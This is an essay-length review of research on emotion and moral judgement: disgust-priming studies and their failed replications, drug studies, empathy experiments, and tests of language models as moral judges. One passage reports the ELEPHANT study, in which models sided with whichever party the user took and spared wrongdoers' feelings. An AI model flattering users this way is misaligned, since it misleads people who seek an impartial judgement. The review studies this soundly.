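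Most of these experiments use disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that anger is usually a response to an apparent offence, so an angry person has often already made a moral judgement. A bad smell, however, can disgust someone who hasn't seen anyone do wrong. If the smell makes that person condemn a liar more harshly, the disgust itself seems to be responsible.

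### Hypnosis, smells and dirty desks

In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (2005), Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories about wrongdoing, half of which contained their word, and rated the same behaviour as more immoral when the word was there. A second experiment included a story with no wrongdoing, about a student called Dan who organises discussions and tries to choose topics that will interest both professors and students. Some people who felt the pang still thought badly of Dan, and one explained that he seemed to be up to something.

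Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, tested four ways of inducing disgust. They used a spray that smells of flatulence, sat people at a filthy desk, asked them to remember something disgusting, or showed them a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a foul public toilet. Each method made some people's moral judgements more severe, but the last three affected only people who pay close attention to their own bodies.

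*Scents of right and wrong* describes the common explanation that people sometimes mistake a feeling they already have for a reaction to what they are judging. They are most likely to do this when they haven't noticed where the feeling came from.

Other researchers soon had trouble getting the same results. In another study from 2008, Schnall and two colleagues found that people who washed their hands after a disgusting film judged less harshly than people who didn't. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated this in 2014 with enough participants to have a 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, and found no difference. Schnall objected in *Clean Data* that so many of the new participants had given very severe ratings that there was little room for disgust to raise them further. Yarkoni rejected this explanation in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, &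 Donnellan (2014)* (2014).

Some of the failures don't depend on that dispute. Landy and Goodwin list other failed experiments, which used disgusting pictures, the same kind of spray, or a word that people had learned to associate with disgust. In almost all of them, the participants felt disgusted but didn't judge more harshly.

### The average effect

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished. They measured each effect as the difference between the average judgements of the disgusted and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the disgusted group judged more harshly.

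| Experiments | Average effect | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| 31 published | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| 19 unpublished | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

An effect of 0.11 is small. A randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53 per cent of the time.

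The correction addresses the tendency of small published experiments to report large effects. Chance should push the results of small experiments both above and below the true effect, so some with weak or negative results probably went unpublished. The correction estimated that ten were missing and filled in results for them. Nobody can know what those experiments found, or whether they exist, so −0.01 is a rough figure. But the unpublished experiments that Landy and Goodwin did obtain also averaged close to zero.

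Even 0.11 may be too high. Someone sitting at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it, and someone watching the film may disapprove of the addict. In either case, moral disapproval rather than disgust could influence their answer to the next question. Disgust may also have no special role. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water while they judged offences. In the first of two studies, those with a hand in ice water judged most severely.

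Schnall and her co-authors replied in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. The uncorrected average gives them some support, as does the larger effect that Landy and Goodwin found for nasty tastes and smells. Landy and Goodwin defended their conclusions in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*.

Later experiments support the sceptics. The largest effect for tastes and smells came from a 2011 study by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, in which fewer than 60 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral before judging. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated the study in 11 laboratories with 1,137 people and found no reliable increase in severity after the bitter drink. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports two more experiments, with 1,412 people between them. Disgust did not directly make their judgements more severe,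 however sensitive they were to their own bodies. If half the participants were in the disgusted groups, a pooled analysis would have detected an effect of 0.17 about nine times in ten, but an effect of 0.11 only about half the time. These two experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the published average than against a tiny effect.

A recent meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), seems to contradict this. It combined 101 studies and found an average effect of 0.40. But 49 of these studies only measured correlations, for example between how easily people feel disgust and how harshly they judge. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) also found such a correlation (.23) in data from 72,443 people, but this doesn't show whether disgust causes harshness. Conservatives tend to be more easily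 disgusted and, at least in some conditions, more punitive, so political outlook could explain both. The meta-analysis also left out unpublished work, where most of the disappointing results had been.

Salvo and colleagues found an average effect of 0.30 for temporary disgust alone. The effect seemed to depend on what the disgust was about. The average was −0.03 in eight studies where the disgust wasn't aimed at anyone and participants judged other people, and 0.68 in 12 studies where both the disgust and the judgement were about other people. Results varied a great deal within each group, and the difference between the groups became uncertain once Salvo and colleagues removed the most extreme studies. Still, it would make sense if disgust at a person affected judgements of people more than disgust at a smell did.

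Disgust could still be a poor guide to moral judgment. The title of a 2024 paper, *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, suggests how it could mislead. A jury might think a foul-smelling man more likely to be a thief, even though his smell is irrelevant to the charge.

A bad smell in the room is not a reason to condemn a liar more severely, so a judge who does so because of the smell is making a mistake, whichever moral theory is right. An agent without emotions would never make this mistake. But if the effect is 0.11 or less, people with emotions rarely make it either, so the agent's advantage would be slight.

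### Two drugs

Drugs can change people's reactions to the harm they are judging, rather than add an unrelated feeling. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) tested up to 30 healthy volunteers after a single 30-milligram dose of citalopram. This antidepressant prolongs the action of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. On other occasions the same people took a placebo or a drug that acts on a different chemical. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had taken.

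Citalopram made people less willing to harm one person to save several in "personal" dilemmas like Footbridge, but not in cases like Switch. Ventromedial damage makes people more willing, so the result fits Greene's dual-process theory. Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, add that almost the whole effect came from volunteers who scored high for empathy. However, the sample was so small that the high- and low-empathy halves each had only about 15 people at most.

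Citalopram may not have changed what anyone felt. Siegel and Crockett suggest that serotonin makes people hold back when they face something unpleasant. They mention an experiment in which a negative mood made people more likely to say no, both when asked whether it was permissible to harm one person to save many and when asked whether it was permissible *not* to. If citalopram works like that, the volunteers may have become more likely to reject whatever the question proposed, without becoming more sensitive to the victim.

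In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) later offered people money to accept real electric shocks for themselves or a stranger. Citalopram made them give up more money to prevent shocks to either person. The drug's effect therefore isn't limited to hypothetical trolley dilemmas, but it may be a general dislike of harm, with no special connection to morality.

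Propranolol blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline, and people take it to slow the heart or steady their nerves. In *Beta Adrenergic Blockade Reduces Utilitarian Judgement* (2013), Sylvia Terbeck and her colleagues gave 40 milligrams of it or a placebo to about 40 healthy volunteers. Those who took propranolol had slower heart rates but reported no difference in mood. They were more likely to call acts such as pushing the man off the footbridge unacceptable, though again only in personal dilemmas. If bodily arousal makes people reject such acts, propranolol should have had the opposite effect.

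A drug expected to strengthen aversion to harm and a drug expected to weaken arousal shifted judgements in the same direction. Terbeck and her colleagues concluded that arousal doesn't drive the aversion. They also found that people on the placebo took longer over personal dilemmas than impersonal ones, while people on propranolol didn't. Perhaps arousal normally makes people hesitate long enough to consider the case for pushing. But both experiments were small, and the history of the disgust studies is a good reason not to rely much on either.

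As with the brain-injured patients, a changed verdict on these dilemmas isn't clearly better or worse. *Normal Human Variation* makes a similar point in response to John Harris and Sarah Chan, who asked whether someone more averse to harming people would have tackled a terrorist on an aeroplane, as the passenger Jasper Schuringa did in 2009. The paper replies that the citalopram evidence is about harming innocent people in hypothetical cases with no agreed answer, whereas nearly everyone thinks Schuringa was right. Giving volunteers clear cases like his would reveal more about reliability.

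### Sympathy for one child

C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied a case where people largely agree about what is fair. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), they played participants an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness. Sheri was on the waiting list of a charity that could improve such children's lives, behind children who were needier or had waited longer. The participants, who didn't know the story was invented, could leave her in her place or move her ahead of the others.

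The experimenters had asked some participants to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Of those who listened objectively, 33 per cent moved her up, compared with 73 per cent of those who imagined her feelings. Sympathy for Sheri led people to put her ahead of children who had a better claim but whom they had never heard speak.

People might decide to move Sheri even if they judge it unfair, though. In Batson's other experiment in the same paper, participants assigned a pleasant task to one person and an unpleasant task to another. Those who felt empathy for one of the two often favoured that person, yet they agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral than impartiality. Empathy seems to have changed what they did more than what they judged. Someone who felt the same empathy but only had to judge what was fair might have judged correctly.

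Virtue theorists can also reply that this pity was untrained, since the participants had just worked up a strong feeling for one child on instruction. Someone with well-trained compassion would also feel for the children she hadn't heard, and this would stop her from moving Sheri ahead of them.

This is plausible, but it explains nothing if the only sign that people have trained compassion is that they leave Sheri where she is on the waiting list. A test would have to identify people with trained feelings beforehand. For instance, families could name the nurses who had been most compassionate towards their dying children, and experimenters could compare these nurses with new nurses and with administrators who know the rules for waiting lists but rarely meet patients.

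Each participant would get the children's files along with the interview. In half the cases the list would be right, and in the other half a clerk would have overlooked something that made Sheri the neediest child. A reliable judge would move her up the list only in the second half. If the compassionate nurses did this best, and did it better when the interviews moved them, the virtue theorists would have good evidence. If they did well but felt little, experience might have taught them what to look for in a file. If the administrators did equally well, knowing the rules and reading carefully would seem to be enough.

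A simpler experiment would let ordinary participants hear from the children above Sheri on the list as well as from Sheri. If they then left the list unchanged, the original favouritism came from feeling for only one child. That would support the virtue theorists, although the participants who listened objectively mostly left the list unchanged after hearing only Sheri.

### What changing an emotion can prove

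Eggers distinguishes two readings of the claim that emotions are sufficient for moral judgement. On the strong reading, anyone who has certain emotions must make a moral judgement. On the weak reading, emotions can alter a judgement in combination with other causes. The disgust experiments could support only the weak reading, because the stories that participants judged gave them reasons to disapprove.

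The story about Dan comes closer to supporting the strong reading, because he did nothing wrong. Landy and Goodwin found 13 experiments that included harmless acts like his, with an average effect of 0.21. But the published experiments averaged 0.33, while the unpublished ones averaged 0.14, an effect not significantly different from zero. And if the emotion were sufficient by itself, everyone who felt the pang would have condemned Dan, but most people who feel sick, on a ferry for example, don't conclude that anybody has done wrong.

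Jesse Prinz also relies on interviews by Haidt and his colleagues about harmless taboo acts. In one story, a brother and sister sleep together once, in secret and using contraception. Many people called this wrong, and still did after the interviewer had answered their reasons. Haidt calls them "morally dumbfounded", and Prinz infers that feeling alone produced their verdicts. Eggers doubts they had run out of reasons. One woman objected that a child might be deformed, and when the interviewer insisted there would be no child, she said that abstinence is safest. She may still have thought the risk too high. Others may have stuck to their verdicts because the interviewer had embarrassed them.

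Even if emotions could alter every moral judgement, it wouldn't follow that moral judgements consist of emotions. Fear can make a passenger overestimate the chance of a crash, but his estimate is still a belief. Eggers adds that a cause is normally distinct from its effect, so a verdict caused by disgust is presumably something other than that disgust. He also notes that the two halves of the argument rely on different emotions. People who think emotion is necessary usually cite psychopathic people's lack of empathy, while the experiments on whether it is sufficient use disgust, anger and happiness.

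The small effect of irrelevant disgust counts heavily against the view that any strong negative feeling is enough to make people condemn an act. It is much weaker evidence about whether a judge needs feelings about the case itself. A cook who has just eaten chilli may still judge a soup correctly because she knows to ignore the burning in her mouth, but this doesn't show that she could judge the soup without tasting it. When plunging an arm into a disgusting goo had no effect on people's verdicts, Schnall and her co-authors similarly suggested that the participants knew exactly why they felt disgusted and discounted the feeling.

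Landy and Goodwin doubted that discounting could explain the overall pattern, because the bitter drink had a large effect even though its taste was obvious. Their objection is weaker now that 11 laboratories have failed to repeat that result. They also describe how Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman studied feelings about the case itself. Participants read dilemmas in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Their verdicts depended more on which choice they thought would do least harm than on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. This result favours the rationalists, although sympathy may have helped participants see how bad the harm was.

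Feelings could also influence moral views long before someone makes a particular judgement. Butterfill, in *Does emotion influence moral judgment or merely motivate morally relevant action?*, compares moral views with people's untaught views about moving objects. Years of watching things fall and roll may lead someone to expect a ball to move a certain way, and briefly altering what she sees wouldn't change that expectation much. Similarly, someone who has often felt sick at cruelty may have formed a settled view of it that a spray or a pill will hardly affect. On this account, the experiments don't test whether emotion shapes moral views as they develop.

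These experiments can't refute the operational claim either, because all the participants had emotions. The people in the comparison groups had ordinary feelings about the stories, the participants who listened objectively to Sheri were still listening to a dying child, and the volunteers on propranolol reported their usual moods. Even if people judge as well with less emotion, it would be a mistake to conclude that they could judge reliably with none.

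## How well language models judge moral cases

Unlike the volunteers, patients and offenders in these experiments, a large language model may lack emotions altogether. Researchers disagree about whether it does, because some models contain internal states that function in some ways like emotions. Companies train these models on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue, then usually train them further on ratings of their answers by people or other models. The finished model will give a verdict on almost any moral problem, although it has no body and had no upbringing.

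If a model feels nothing and still judges reliably, the operational claim is false. The developmental claim is harder to test this way because, although the model had no childhood in which to learn from its own pity or shame, nearly all the text it was trained on was written by people who had learned that way.

### Advice that people like

Several researchers have compared models with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' letters in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) gave GPT-4 dilemmas from the column. People recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy rated how useful they found its advice and Appiah's, and the ratings did not differ significantly.

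*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as a little more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and that nuance was the only quality on which the two did not differ. In another study in the paper, people preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary Americans.

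The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American that ethical dilemmas don't usually have straightforward right answers, and he doubted that crowds recruited online could evaluate advice about them. Companies also train models partly on which answers people like, so a test that asks people which advice they like resembles that training, and a model could do well on it by being courteous and thorough. The letters to newspapers also make the task easier, because their writers have already decided which facts matter.

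### Finding the facts that matter

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to remove that help. They asked six models and a group of lay people to list the morally relevant facts in a case, weigh them, explain why each one mattered, reach a verdict, and say what else they would want to know. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced all six. Hundreds of other people then compared the answers in pairs.

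The first experiment used 12 cases from published collections, and no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks. The second used 12 stories from an unpublished database. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, which can signal what is at stake, and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three models did significantly worse than the lay people at picking out the relevant facts, and the other three did not differ significantly from them. The fitted scores imply that assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of those facts to the lay person's about 53 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 41 per cent in the second. In the second experiment, they would prefer Gemini 1.5 Flash's list about 45 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V3's about 47 per cent.

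This test comes closer than any other test of language models to testing moral perception, and the result is roughly what we would expect from a judge without emotions if de Sousa's argument is right.

But the gap is modest, and the human answers were selected for quality. In both experiments, the researchers compared the models with only the best human answer to each case, which in the first experiment came from a pool of four to six. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than these selected answers, but it may not have done worse than typical ones. The assessors may also have been reacting to style, since models and people write differently. And on the new cases, no model's overall conclusions were significantly worse than the lay people's. A judge can leave a relevant fact off a list and still reach the right verdict if other facts already settle the matter.

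In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with such cases, or it helps in ways lay assessors can't recognise.

Some of the same researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion a year later. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight then-current models on 1,000 short cases. They added distractions to each case, such as an unrelated emotional story, pointless details or an old chat on another subject, and measured whether each model's list of relevant facts kept the same meaning. The number of facts listed often changed, but the similarity in meaning stayed above the threshold the researchers had set.

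A model could pass this consistency check by listing "honesty, fairness and possible harm" for every case. To address this, the researchers rely on earlier evidence that models do well on clean cases.

The cases may also explain why the two studies disagree. In 2025 the researchers removed morally charged words from the cases. In 2026 they had a model write the cases, scored each one with a dictionary of such words, and favored those with the highest scores. A model will probably notice a betrayal in a paragraph about parking if the text says "she betrayed him", but it would have a harder time if the text said that she had shown his letters to his brother.

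A stable list doesn't guarantee a stable verdict either. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports several cases in which irrelevant material in the prompt led models to behave immorally.

In both tests of sensitivity, researchers told the models to look for morally relevant facts. The visitor in the hospital had no such instruction. He was trying to cheer up his friend, and he missed the late laugh because he wasn't looking for anything. Researchers could come closer to his situation by giving a model some other job, such as improving the visitor's jokes, along with a long description of the room that includes the sheet as one detail among many. They would then check whether the model mentioned the patient's embarrassment without being asked.

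### Verdicts that change with the wording

Dilemmas can test whether a model gives the same answer to the same question. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and describes a first study with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, even in everyday problems. According to 404 Media, the researchers based these problems on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice. PsyPost notes that the human participants showed no such tendency.

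*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains how to detect a preference for inaction, which is easy to confuse with a preference for answering "no". In one of its cases, a driver has hit a deer and left it in agony, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend is waiting to be told, and the question is whether to ask him to do it. In the other, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes and then no, while someone who thinks it should live will answer no and then yes. A judge who answers no both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so those answers can't be based on what should happen to the deer.

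Lee and colleagues wrote 218 pairs like this. For some of the 13 models, the table gives the percentage of pairs on which the model gave each pattern of answers.

| Judge | No both times | Yes both times | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
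| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| Someone tossing a coin | 25 | 25 | 50 |

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The two smallest models in the table answered less consistently than coin flips would have. In all three families where Lee and colleagues could compare sizes, the larger model answered no to both questions less often, though they point out that the models' training may also have differed.

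The figures probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues kept only cases on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. Across the first eight models, these cases produced a double "no" 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for cases drawn at random from the full set. They didn't test people on the pairs, so we can't tell how many of the inconsistencies people would share.

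Eight models gave consistent answers to 64 per cent of the pairs when they answered at once, 72 per cent when told to think step by step, and 68 per cent when told to state a moral principle first and then apply it. Asking them to imagine the case with the default reversed reduced the figure to 42 per cent. One small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, did much worse when it had to state a principle, saying no both times in 90 per cent of the pairs. Explicit reasoning can therefore make an artificial judge more consistent, as a rationalist would expect, but some ways of starting the reasoning make it much less consistent.

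The lean towards "no" may have little to do with morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models it tested tended to reply "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) examined the bias more closely in ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, the newest models named in any of these tests. He gave them 20 dilemmas in many equivalent forms, more than 1.3 million times in all. He varied the question, the order of the options and their labels separately, so he could tell whether a model's bias was towards a word, a position among the options or a kind of verdict.

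Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without extended reasoning, had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 was a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards whichever option came last. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, GPT-5.6-Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition, with a bias of 0.42. It looked almost unbiased on an ordinary check that reverses the question. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum level of reasoning, but several without reasoning. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

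Huang also found that these models' underlying views were fairly stable. Their ratings of each course of action on a scale stayed much the same across 24 ways of asking. When he let them state a decision in their own words and had another model classify it, the results agreed well with the ratings (the median correlation was 0.87). Similarly, a person confused by double negatives on a form may still have a clear opinion on the question. A single yes-or-no answer from these models is unreliable whatever the cause, but such answers don't show that the models can't tell which act is worse.

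### Taking the user's side

Another irrelevant influence is who is asking. For example, two flatmates might fall out because one told the landlord about the other's dog. If each describes the quarrel fairly to a model and asks whether he did anything wrong, the model should not tell each that he was right and the other was wrong, since the facts are the same.

In *ELEPHANT*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models each side of a moral conflict in turn. In 48 per cent of cases, the models supported whichever side the user had taken. When the writer of a story from the Reddit forum had clearly behaved badly, the models were also much more likely than people to spare the writer's feelings.

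People who side with their friends usually do so because they care about them. A language model that feels no affection can still side with the user if raters have rewarded agreeable answers, so having no feelings for either person in a dispute between flatmates doesn't make it impartial.

### Emotional words

Smells and moods hardly seem to affect people's moral verdicts. An agent without emotions can't be in a mood, but it might still react to emotional words. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a feeling to each of 4,678 debatable situations from the same Reddit forum. A sentence about buying a puppy from a breeder instead of a shelter became "Feeling joy, I am buying..." or "Feeling remorse, I am buying...". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

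Usually, positive feelings raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The smallest models' ratings shifted most. Qwen-3-8B's moved by an average of 1.21 points upwards and 1.15 downwards, while GPT-5.1's moved by 0.12 and 0.24. But remorse made acts seem more acceptable, and relief made them seem less so, perhaps because a person who feels relieved has been expecting trouble.

Some of these shifts may be reasonable, because the feelings of the person who acts can be evidence about why he acts. Someone who cuts his daughter off from the internet in sadness has probably thought about it longer than someone who does it in anger, and Aristotle would have said that their feelings make a difference to what they are doing. The people in the disgust experiments had no such reason to change their judgments, since the bad smell came from the experimenter.

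Saim and Jiang's other test is better evidence of error. It used sets of four claims about what people deserve. For example, a woman may be justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is her birthday, but not because she cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same feeling to all four claims in a set, so the reasonable claims should still have been rated higher. When the feeling was negative, Llama 3.1 8B rated the unreasonable claims higher in 20 per cent of the sets, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Saim and Jiang compared the emotional sentences only with the originals, so adding any phrase, such as "On Tuesday", might have caused some of these reversals.

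Four people also rated 100 of the Reddit situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with positive feelings and 4.07 with negative ones, so on average they did not judge an act more harshly when the feeling was negative. Four people are too few to show how people in general judge, and their ratings differed widely. One rated acts 0.85 higher when the feeling was negative, and another rated them 0.26 lower.

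Even so, the small models seem to have a fault that looks emotional but may not involve emotion. People write about anger and disgust mostly when somebody has done wrong, so a model that learns this association may judge an act more harshly because the word "disgust" appears beside it. An agent without emotions could therefore condemn a liar because the story mentions a bad smell, even though a real smell in the room would not affect its judgment.

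In other settings, models give too little weight to emotion. Saim and Jiang mention earlier research in which models judging full Reddit posts overlooked emotional cues that people relied on. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied how emotionally striking a case was, its consequences, and how close the people were to each other. Nearly all of the 22 models changed their preferences in response, but those whose ordinary verdicts were most like people's did not necessarily shift as people did.

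### What an outsider should get wrong

If models were in the position of McDowell's outsider, they should make baffling mistakes on unfamiliar cases. Some of their mistakes are bizarre, such as making the deer's life depend on whether the friend has already started. But most of the oddities concern the form of the question, and a preference for the word "no" doesn't show that a model has misunderstood cruelty.

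The mistakes that do involve moral content look more like what Jackson, Pettit and Smith would predict. They become less common in larger models, and the better models in Saim and Jiang's tests seldom confused a reasonable claim with an unreasonable one. This is weak support for their view, because larger models haven't necessarily seen more examples and the tests contain few truly new cases. None of these studies compared moral words with non-moral words of similar difficulty, which Väyrynen's view would require.

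Shapelessness could still be true even if models applied "cruel" correctly to new cases, because the models, unlike McDowell's outsider, have learned from novels, sermons and family arguments full of evaluative words.

### Whose feelings did the work?

Even if a future model gave the right verdict in every case anyone tried, human feelings could have contributed in at least two ways. People who feel anger, shame and regret would have written most of its training text, and the people who rated its answers may have marked some down for sounding callous. Its success might therefore show that a judge doesn't need feelings, or only that a judge without them can reproduce verdicts that depended on other people's feelings.

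*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an old medical program that learned from one professional ethicist. She marked how strongly each of four duties applied to a case, such as a patient refusing treatment, and said which response was right. The program worked out a procedure that reproduced all her verdicts and applied it to new cases. At best, then, it approximated what she would have said about them. If pity helped her judge, the program's verdicts depended on her pity, even though the program felt none.

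A language model has learned from millions of people instead of one, and it has to work out for itself which considerations apply. Its judgements often resemble people's, even where theorists attribute people's judgements to emotion. Greene's theory, for example, attributes people's refusal to push the man off the footbridge to an emotional reaction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how two models answered when researchers asked them 1,000 times each. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man, and it recommended pulling the lever in the Switch case 41.5 per cent of the time. The other model, o1-mini, recommended pushing the man 40.1 per cent of the time and pulling the lever 99.2 per cent of the time.

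GPT-4o could have given these answers without feeling any horror, because its training data included what people say about the case. *A moral Turing test* found that even the older GPT-3.5 models treated harm up close differently from harm at a distance. The gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini suggests that a company can change such verdicts a good deal by training a model differently.

Language models don't simply copy human moral judgments. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gave models choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Compared with human respondents, most of the GPT-4o models had about twice as strong a preference for sparing people who were obeying the law, but a weaker preference for saving the young. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* found that its two models avoided direct personal harm in cases where people were more willing to accept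 it. Models are also more biased than people towards inaction and towards answering "no", which Cheung and her colleagues traced to the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses the distinction between moral performance and moral competence that Haas and colleagues drew the same year. A competent judge gives acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger sense of moral competence that includes motivation and concern for others, and says current models lack it. Reliability doesn't require concern for others, but it does require more than a facsimile, because a model that had memorised the right answers would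 be correct only as long as the questions stayed the same.

Kilov and colleagues compare moral judgement with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would repeat their common mistakes, such as assuming that multiplication always makes a number bigger, and so would be bad at arithmetic. It is harder to tell whether a system is good at moral judgement or only at predicting people's moral judgements, because we have no equivalent of a calculator to check the answers.

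Another possibility, besides copying and understanding, is that a language model has learned what hurts people and why, and can apply this to a kind of injury that nobody has written about. Similarly, someone who has studied hundreds of town maps may have learned enough about how towns grow to guess where a new street leads, even though all his evidence comes from surveyors.

### An experiment with new wrongs

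To find out how well a language model judges moral cases, experimenters would need cases unlike anything in its training text. They could base these on things that people have only recently become able to do to one another. For example, suppose a company sells pairs of lamps, each of which glows when the owner of the other is awake. A woman has one, and her father, who lives in another country, has the other. After he dies, she keeps hers on a shelf, where it stays dark. Her lodger thinks the lamp is going to waste, so he connects it to his brother's lamp without telling her.

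Most readers will see that this is wrong before they can explain why. The story doesn't mention any distress. A second version would add some by having the woman wake in the night, see the lamp glowing, and believe for a moment that her father is alive. In a third version, she has asked the lodger to connect the lamp to his brother's, so that a judge who condemns every story with a lamp and a dead father will get it wrong.

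The experimenters would write a hundred cases in which the story states the harm and a hundred in which it doesn't, with permissible acts making up half of each group. They would add a hundred familiar cases for comparison. They would use a model whose makers had published its training text, and search that text for similar cases. To settle the right answers, they would ask panels of people to judge the cases separately, discuss their reasons, and judge again, keeping only the cases on which nearly everyone agreed. This would still favour judges who resemble the panel, but the verdict on a clear case is less likely to depend on the panel's biases.

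Here are some invented scores out of 100. In each group, someone guessing would get about 50.

| Judge | Familiar cases | New cases, harm stated | New cases, harm unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with ordinary feelings | 90 | 88 | 85 |
| A model that copies verdicts | 92 | 58 | 54 |
| A model that has learned reasons but can't foresee new harms | 92 | 89 | 60 |
| A model that has learned what hurts people | 92 | 89 | 84 |

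The third row would be the most interesting result for the dispute about feeling. A model with this result would judge it wrong to make a bereaved woman believe for a moment that her father is alive, but it wouldn't predict that the lamp might do this. It would resemble the people who had never felt pain, who underestimated injuries when the victim showed no sign of pain. The fourth row would suggest that a judge can foresee new harms from other people's accounts of past ones alone.

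A low score in the last column might have another cause, such as not knowing how lamps work. The experimenters should therefore ask each judge factual questions too, for example when the lamp will next glow. They should also test people with very little empathy. If those people knew the facts and still made the same mistakes as the model, a lack of feeling would be a likely cause in both. If they did well, a lack of feeling would be a less likely explanation of the model's failure.

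A second experiment would control a model's training text. Researchers would train two small models from scratch, one on the full text and the other on the same text without any passage where someone condemns mocking the sick or is hurt by it. Both models would still learn about illness, jokes and embarrassment. If both then judged the joke about the smell in the hospital room to be unkind, the model trained on the filtered text must have reached that verdict from what it had learned about other cases, because it had no such verdict to copy.

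The experimenters couldn't extend this very far. If they removed every passage in which people show that they care about anything, they would be left with texts such as timetables and chemistry papers, and a model trained on those couldn't learn what hurts people. If it then judged moral cases badly, that would show that a judge needs information about people's feelings, but not that it needs feelings of its own.

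## Substitutes for emotion in artificial agents

An agent can know what hurts people and still not think of it in time. A visitor who jokes about the smell in a hospital room presumably knows that sick people are easily embarrassed, but doesn't think of it while trying to be funny. In people, an emotion often brings such knowledge to mind. Engineers have proposed other mechanisms for doing this in artificial agents, and researchers have found states inside language models that may already serve part of the same function.

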